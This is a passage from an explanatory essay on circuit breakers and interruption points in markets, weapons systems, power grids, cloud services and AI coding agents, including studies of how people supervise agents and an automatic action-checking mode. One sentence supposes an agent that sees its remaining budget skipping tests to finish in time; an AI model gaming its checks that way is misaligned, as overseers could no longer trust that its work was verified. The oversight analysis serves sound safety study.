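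The halts do show that detection and action can be slow even when the decision is automatic. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* explains that the official index uses the previous day's closing price for each stock until that stock has its first qualifying trade of the day. On 9 March the breaker therefore took 4 minutes and 13 seconds to trip. By IEX's calculation, an index based on current prices would have tripped it one second after the opening. The futures exchange did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff halted trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

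### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large stocks paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended trading for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. After the first halt, its loss grew from 5 to 7 percent in six minutes. Those six minutes accounted for 11 percent of the day's trading in the index's stocks, according to a UBS analyst's report carried by cnyes (2016). The analyst thought fear of being unable to sell had made investors sell faster.

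On 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and lasted one or two minutes before the second threshold closed the market. Some trades went through after each threshold was reached, because calculating the index and stopping the trading systems took time. Tang (2016) reports that the actual falls were therefore 5.38 and 7.21 percent.

The regulator withdrew the breaker that day. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes its spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts and investors told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together. The regulator's statement, which Økonomisk Ugebrev reproduces in translation, also mentions a *magnet effect*, in which investors trade early when the price nears a threshold and so push it closer.

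The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when its breaker tripped for the first time after a fall of 4.5 percent. When trading resumed, prices kept falling and reached the second threshold, at about 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group writes that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may all have added to the selling.

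### Do traders rush to sell?

A magnet effect would make a breaker raise the chance of the event it is supposed to contain. Someone who may need cash today could otherwise wait for a better price, but has reason to sell now if the market might shut first. If enough people think this way, their selling brings the halt closer.

The magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because a circuit breaker or price limit is near, is hard to measure. A market near its threshold has already fallen a long way, and frightened people also sell when there is no breaker. For example, *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports that buy orders vanished and sell orders soared as stocks reached their lower price limits on crash days. The paper presents this as confirmation of a magnet effect, but ordinary panic could produce the same pattern.

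*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices reach a set threshold. It finds that volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and reports that market data support the model's predictions.

Studies of real trading disagree.

- Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found none. Trading became slower and less aggressive as prices neared the threshold, and falling prices even turned round.
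- *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found that traders calmed down near the limits on single stocks, especially the lower ones.
- *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews two studies of Taiwan that found a magnet effect, though one of them found only weak evidence for falling prices.
- *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull towards upper limits on single stocks grew up to sixfold as a market-wide halt came closer, but it had data on only a few such stocks.

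The US record of March 2020 shows no obvious pull toward the halt thresholds either. The index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and reversed before reaching the 7 percent threshold. On 16 March it fell 12.18 percent without reaching the 13 percent threshold. But this is only a handful of days, and on 16 March the first halt came one second after the opening, so nobody had time to rush to trade before it.

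The length of the halt may explain much of the disagreement. Traders have little reason to panic about a short pause but good reason to fear losing the rest of the day. The two clearest cases of prices falling rapidly to a threshold, in 1997 and 2016, both involved a second threshold that closed the market for the day. If so, the untested 20 percent threshold is the one to worry about in the United States, and the MWCB Working Group says it has no data to judge it.

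Designers can also change what trips the circuit breaker. Using a theoretical model, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found that a halt triggered by volatility had weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level.

### Where to put a breaker

Hubs are a good place for a breaker because one breaker there protects many connections. In the experiments on teams of AI agents, an error planted with a coordinator spread far more widely than one planted with a worker. But a false trip at a hub stops everything that passes through it.

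A breaker also belongs just before any irreversible action. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached its router, but the error arose inside the router, so those checks could not detect it. The SEC's rule required controls immediately before orders went to the market, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under that rule (SEC, 2013). Where people can reverse an action, a slower check may be enough. After the halts of March 2020, for instance, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come in too late.

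Where separately owned systems connect, each side needs its own breaker. Knight's errors moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, so other investors traded at distorted prices. Those investors could not switch off Knight's router, but the exchanges could pause the affected stocks, and a broker can disconnect itself without anyone's permission. If the two sides are closely linked, they need to stop together. When stocks halt but futures trade for another minute, sellers can switch to futures.

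The breaker needs a current and independent measurement wherever it is placed. It will trip late or not at all if it relies on stale data, like the index on 9 March, or on the same faulty perception as a self-driving car's planner.

### When it should trip

A low threshold stops real faults early but causes more false trips. If p is the probability that something is really wrong, stopping is worthwhile when

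p × damage prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false trip

Suppose stopping Knight's router by mistake would have cost $1 million in lost business, and stopping a real fault ten minutes sooner would have saved $100 million. Staff should then have stopped the router as soon as the chance of a fault exceeded about 1 percent. Staff who wait until they are sure of the cause require far more certainty than that.

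An automatic breaker needs a fixed limit, so its designer has to compare costs over whole years instead of at single moments. In the following example, a false trip costs $2,000 and a real fault does $10,000 of damage a minute. Without a breaker, people take 45 minutes to stop the fault.

| Limit | False trips a year | Minutes to stop a fault | Yearly cost with one fault a year | Yearly cost with one fault in ten years |
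|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 1 | $210,000 | $201,000 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| High | 1 | 10 | $102,000 | $12,000 |
| No breaker | 0 | 45 | $450,000 | $45,000 |

With one fault a year, the medium limit is best. If engineers make faults ten times rarer, the high limit becomes best, and the low limit costs more than having no breaker at all. But if the owners respond to the better reliability by running the system faster, so that a fault does $100,000 of damage a minute, yearly costs return to their earlier level and the medium limit is best again. Better reliability therefore justifies a looser breaker only if the damage rate has not risen with it.

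When faults are rare, a useful breaker also looks unreliable. With the medium limit and one fault in ten years, 100 of every 101 trips are false. Staff who see only false trips may well switch the breaker off, even though it saves $22,000 a year on average.

A limit that was suitable when it was set can become unsuitable as the system changes. The first US thresholds, which the SEC approved in 1988, were drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which were then 12 and 19 percent. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that this was only 4.5 percent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentages and chose 10, 20 and 30, which proved too high in 2010. The present first threshold of 7 percent would have caused 16 halts between 1962 and early 2021, or about one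 every four years.

Limits on total change and limits on the rate of change catch different problems. A band around the average price of the last five minutes catches a sudden jump but can miss a slow slide, because the band moves with the price. A limit on the day's total fall catches the slide but may react late to a sudden drop that starts from a high point. US markets use both, and most automated systems probably should too.

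An automatic interruption point also needs a rule for restarting. Since October 2020, US index futures have reopened five minutes before the end of a 15-minute stock trading halt, so that traders can see where prices are heading before stocks reopen. This resembles the half-open state of a software circuit breaker, which lets a small part of the traffic through to test the connection before allowing the rest.

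### Limits on AI agents

Builders of AI agents have adopted simple versions of these devices. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit released in March 2025, stops an agent that exceeds a set number of turns, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lets users limit turns and spending when it runs unattended. Like the amount of ammunition in Scharre's list, these limits end a failure even if nobody has detected it.

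Limits on the number of turns or the cost of running the model mainly protect against an agent that repeats itself endlessly and runs up a bill. The number of turns is a poor measure of other harm. If an agent can delete one customer record per turn, a limit of 100 turns caps the loss at 100 records. But if a single command can delete the whole database, even a limit of one turn doesn't help. A $50 limit on the cost of running the model doesn't limit what the agent buys with a company's money. A breaker on the payment system or the database, which counts money or records, limits these harms directly.

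Measurements of how well breakers work on agents come mostly from experiments, such as Xie and colleagues' test of a claim-checking layer. In that test, an alarm without a breaker had almost no effect, and removing single claims left far more usable results than stopping whole messages.

Agents may also bring back the magnet effect. Ordinary software cannot anticipate a breaker, but an agent that can see its remaining budget might skip tests to finish before the limit. Hiding the budget would prevent this, but more tasks would stop halfway. It may be better to reserve part of the budget for saving the work and undoing unfinished steps, then restart the agent on one small, reversible task before restoring its full permissions.

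## People as interruption points

A circuit breaker reacts only to what its designer chose to measure, so many systems also rely on a person to notice other problems. How much damage that person can prevent depends on whether the system waits for them and whether they are still paying attention.

### Three arrangements

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes three arrangements for human involvement. When a person is *in the loop*, the machine waits for approval. When a person is *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, nobody can intervene.

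Suppose a program pays a company's invoices, one a minute, and a fault makes it use the wrong account numbers. If a clerk has to approve each payment, a wrong payment goes out only if the clerk misses the error. If the clerk only watches a list of completed payments, notices the fault after 20 minutes and needs 5 more to stop the program, 25 wrong payments go out. If the program sends 500 payments in two seconds, they all go out before anyone can react. The error then continues until there are no more invoices to pay, an automatic limit stops the program or someone notices the missing money.

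A stop button puts a person on the loop only if they can press it before the damage is done. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alert at that moment would probably have come too late for the operator. Training matters too. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Why better machines get worse supervision

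In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people supervise reliable machines badly. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs become harder as failures become rarer.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The machine may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

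Taking over requires skills that fade without use, as well as a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge worried that the plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once controlled them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

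The time people need to take over from an automated system can vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control of an automated car at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a real car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers may respond faster in an emergency, but they have less time to understand the situation.

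Zerilli and colleagues argue that supervision is worst when a machine is very reliable but imperfect. People keep checking a machine that often fails, and one that practically never fails doesn't need checking. Between these extremes, failures are too rare to hold people's attention but still common enough to matter. The problem affects experts as much as beginners, and training does little to reduce it. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues would therefore generally use only machines that are clearly better than people, or divide the work so that people still do part of it. Dividing the work is not enough if the machine's part still needs watching, because people busy with their own tasks check a mostly reliable machine even less.

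The number of errors that get past a human supervisor is the number the machine makes times the share the person misses, so fewer errors can get through even when supervision gets worse. If a machine makes 100 errors a year and a person misses 20 percent, 20 get through. If engineers halve the errors but the person becomes less alert and misses half of them, 25 get through. If engineers cut the errors to 10, at most 10 can get through, even if the person stops looking. Someone who misses one error in five can become at most five times worse, so any reduction in errors of more than fivefold outweighs the loss of attention. A modest improvement is therefore more likely than a large one to increase the number of errors that get through, unless the owners also run the machine faster because they think someone is still checking it.

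### Experiments on missed errors

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of how well people notice a rare danger among routine requests. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and the researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

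The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they don't explain why the testers became less careful as it went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing these requests with its own automatic check.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a mistake that the basic checks did not detect. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases where they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. Better programmers caught more mistakes, but people with more experience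 of AI agents did not.

Obvious failures seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. Right after a task in which the checks had failed, they caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The last figure comes from only six people, so the real decline may be much smaller. But the agent's code was wrong in two thirds of tasks, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most people have at work.

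### The Patriot shoot-downs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the software is more likely to confuse one object with another, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to intercept ballistic missiles too quickly for people to control each step. The Army came to trust the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

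Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that tests of the Patriot missile system had revealed classification errors, but that this information never reached operators' training. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

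The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the software's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says this description was too broad, because it covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also failed to answer an electronic identification signal, probably because of a power failure its crew did not know about.

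The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the ministry's inquiry, while Hawley's 2007 report says less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, since the inquiry studied this accident in detail and Hawley mentions the time only in passing. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They followed the rules for self-defence, but they had little information to check the software's classification against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they lacked the codes for a second identification signal. A human check adds little if the person has only the machine's own classification to go on.

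Commanders then put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but they left the software in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed it. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

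The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, about 20,000 for each one that Patriot shot down. Patriot was very reliable by that measure, but US batteries fired on only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Operators could therefore see the software handle thousands of aircraft correctly and still have good reason to doubt it whenever it was about to fire.

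Trust in the software was only one cause. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's route and its faulty identification equipment. The senior Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended making the cockpit warning work for every failure of that equipment, so a crew would know that other forces might not recognise them.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the software's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Similar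 errors were still frequent in a later test of improved software, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that they still occurred when tests departed from the script.

### How people supervise AI agents

As people gain experience with coding agents, they tend to move from approving actions to watching the agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were still supervising. But they can interrupt only while they are watching. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour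 limit on sustained attention.

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. It is more worrying that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

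Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43 percent among those who didn't. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could matter because heavier users may hear about more problems. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

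Some approval requests give people little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

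Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have by default used auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action. This program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users therefore answer fewer requests, but those requests are more likely to be difficult.

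### What people can still contribute

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to check agents while they run, because testing cannot cover everything an agent might do and reviews of finished work miss some errors. These are good reasons to check during the run, but a program could do the checking. The case for using a person depends on whether people catch errors that a program would miss or have information that it lacks.

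The study with paid testers gives little support to the idea that people catch different errors than automated checks do. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of these. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

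There is better evidence that people have useful knowledge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34 percent cited a risky command. An agent can't always tell what its user wants, and users may have rejected some plans just because they changed their minds. Designers should probably ask people whether the agent is doing the right job and leave most routine safety checks to software.

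Autonomous systems should rarely ask people for approval. Someone who gets 200 requests a day and spends 10 seconds on each spends 33 minutes in total and probably examines none of them properly. The same time would allow three checks of 11 minutes, about as long as participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent on the tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake. These checks are best saved for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests for permission should show whether an action is reversible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps, so more detail isn't always better.

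Practice can keep skills from fading. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She advised against making the automation fail on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Harmless test requests, like those in Anthropic's study, might avoid this problem because the agent keeps working normally. Feedback may also help. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden mistakes participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw how their first three programs had done, although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

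People also need real authority to stop the machine. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system, yet its inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not abort the missile that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had acted as they were trained to. Authority is also of little use to people who have too many machines to watch, as remote staff do when a whole fleet of robotaxis stops at once. The machine also needs a safe way to stop. A coding agent can usually pause between steps, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its pilots must be able to fly it manually.

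## When protective actions spread the failure

A robotaxi that stops when its software's confidence is low protects its passengers, but a hundred stopping together can block a city's streets. Designers usually judge a retry, a disconnection or a safe stop by how it affects the part that performs it. The effect on the whole system depends on how many other parts do the same thing and whether the action eases or worsens the original problem.

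### Overload that outlasts its cause

A program that gets no response to a request usually sends it again. This makes sense for a single program, because most failures are brief. But each retry adds work for a service that may be failing because it is already overloaded.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and users send 600. A program that gets no answer within 10 seconds gives up and tries again, up to three times. The service then freezes for 20 seconds. By the end of the freeze, 12,000 original requests and 6,000 retries are waiting, so a new request will wait 18 seconds. The service now works only on requests whose senders have given up. Every attempt times out, so each request turns into four attempts, and the service soon receives 2,400 a second. The queue grows by 1,400 a second even though the freeze is over and users are sending no more than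 usual. Without retries, the service would have cleared its backlog in 30 seconds.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a general framework for such cases. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and a sustaining effect such as retries keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The service in the example can always recover if users send fewer than 250 requests a second, because even four attempts at each would fit within its capacity. Between 250 and 1,000 requests a second, it works normally but is vulnerable to metastable failure. A 5-second freeze would do no lasting harm, because no request would wait long enough to cause a retry.

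Operators often run systems in the vulnerable range because staying below it wastes capacity. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90 percent of requests, lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. If its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, the overload continues. The cache rarely fails, but using it to carry more traffic makes each failure more damaging.

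Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though a few were uncertain because the reports left out details. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the survey, and engineers had to reduce the load directly in over 55 percent of them. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours.

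A survey of failures can make protective mechanisms look worse than they are, because successful retries go unreported. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, reports that mechanisms such as caches, health checks and load shedding prevent or limit the vast majority of failures. The harm retries can cause is therefore a reason to limit them rather than remove them.

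Random delays prevent retries from arriving together. If 10,000 programs lose their connection at the same moment and all retry after exactly one second, the service gets 10,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time of up to 10 seconds, it gets about 1,000 a second. But random delays don't reduce the total number of retries, so the service in the first example still wouldn't recover. If a limit allowed programs to retry only 10 percent of their requests, that service would receive 660 attempts a second and clear its backlog in about 40 seconds. However, some requests would fail that would have succeeded on a second attempt.

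Retries also multiply when programs call each other in a chain. If three programs in a row each make up to four attempts, one user request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the service at the end of the chain. Letting only one of the programs retry is usually better.

### Amazon's fourteen-hour outage

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in software meant to keep the DynamoDB database reachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program writes plans for where to send the database's traffic, and three copies of a second program apply them. The copies run independently in separate zones so that the system keeps working if one fails.

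That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use before starting, but it did not check again. A second copy then applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second copy's clean-up deleted while it was in use. This emptied the database's address record, and the inconsistency stopped every copy from applying another plan. Having three copies protected AWS against the loss of one but also allowed two to conflict. Rechecking the plan's age at the moment of each change would probably have prevented this.

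Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted more than 14 hours. Problems caused by the recovery took up much of the remaining time. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a *lease* on each one before it can start new virtual servers there. Many leases had expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, but this took so long that leases timed out before it finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this metastable failure, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines.

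Health checks then removed working capacity. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, regularly test each server and stop using any that fails. New servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed some tests and passed others although nothing was wrong with them. Repeatedly removing and restoring them overloaded the testing system, and its delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Some customers had too little left to carry their traffic. The connection errors ended only after engineers turned off the automatic failover, nearly three hours after monitoring detected the problem.

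Other automatic repairs made things worse because AWS could not supply enough new machines. Replacing a machine that looks unhealthy makes sense only while replacements are available. After failed health checks, software shut down some of the machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. In Redshift, a data-analysis service, software tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and some customers' systems were stuck partway through the replacement until the following morning.

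AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose ten servers are each 60 percent busy. Any six can carry the whole load, so removing up to four is safe. If health checks report five failures, a limit of three keeps seven servers in use. Customers notice nothing if the reports are wrong, but if they are right, two of the seven are broken and about 29 percent of requests fail. Removing all five would overload the other five by 20 percent.

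### Data centres that leave the grid together

Power grids also use a form of retry. Many faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, are brief, so equipment disconnects the line and then automatically reconnects it to test whether the fault has cleared. On 10 July 2024, this practice interacted badly with the protection inside data centres in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

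A failed lightning arrester left a permanent fault on a power line. The equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, so the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres switch to backup power if they detect three such dips within a minute, and they stay on it until staff reconnect them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres.

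Apart from the failed lightning device, the equipment on both sides had worked as its owners had set it. A retry set by one company had triggered a breaker that another company had set to trip after three failures. The consequences were mild. Frequency and voltage rose because generation suddenly exceeded demand, and operators brought the voltage back to normal.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, one line fault caused data centres using 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, or 4 percent of its load, though its findings are preliminary and the two waves add up to slightly more. The 2024 event was mostly a common-cause failure, because the data centres reacted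 to the same dips. The second wave in 2026 was a cascade, 37 percent as large as the first wave. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

The main remedy is *ride-through*, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance or returning automatically afterwards. Many data centres have batteries that can carry them through a short dip and then return their demand to the grid. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff normally have to reconnect these data centres to the grid by hand. A ride-through rule must set the depth and duration of the disturbances that equipment has to tolerate, because a data centre still needs to disconnect when the voltage could damage its equipment. The rule also requires owners to accept some risk to their equipment for the benefit of other users.

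The grid's owners can change their settings too. If the equipment had waited until more than a minute after the first dip to try the line again, the data centres would not yet have counted three dips. But a longer wait also keeps a line out of service longer after a brief fault.

Staggering the disconnections is less useful during an overvoltage than when each disconnection eases the problem. If demand exceeds supply, for example, a utility can cut off customers in stages and stop once the frequency recovers. During an overvoltage, each data centre that disconnects raises the voltage for the rest, so different delays would only give operators and automatic equipment more time to lower it.

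The United States does not yet have binding standards for large loads such as data centres. In a May 2026 alert, NERC told grid companies to take seven actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large loads were dropping off or oscillating within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), NERC asks planners to obtain data centres' protection settings and study how they respond to faults. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards by the end of the year. PJM says these will not include ride-through requirements, which it expects in 2027.

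### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, power plants disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, and the voltage rose further each time. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

Operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it and no longer helped hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe the sequence of events.

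| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

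Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Better settings might not have been enough, because the rules left almost no margin. Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that level.

Earlier protective actions also contributed to the blackout. In the half hour before it, power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings. Staff had to reconnect the reactors by hand and didn't have time to do so.

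The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Shedding restores the balance between supply and demand, but it also reduces the current on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. According to Enlit, a Spanish government committee concluded that shedding may have added to the voltage rise. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says more generally that disconnecting either customers or power plants tends to worsen an overvoltage. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, but on this point it agrees with the committee.

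Disconnection did help at the border. Once Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, opening the lines there contained the failure, and the other countries had no significant disturbance. This cut them off from the source of the problem, whereas each plant that left the Spanish grid made the problem worse for those still connected.

The most direct remedy is equipment that lowers the voltage automatically. The expert panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI reports that France has automated about half of its comparable switching equipment. It also reports that 35 devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse. Such devices also need coordinated settings, or they can switch too often and cause abnormal voltages themselves.

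Spain changed its rules in June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to Strategic Energy. The expert panel's March 2026 recommendations go further. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) lists a review of protection settings, stronger ride-through requirements for high voltage, and load shedding that adapts to conditions. It also mentions a common operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin between normal operation and disconnection.

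### Backups and safe stops

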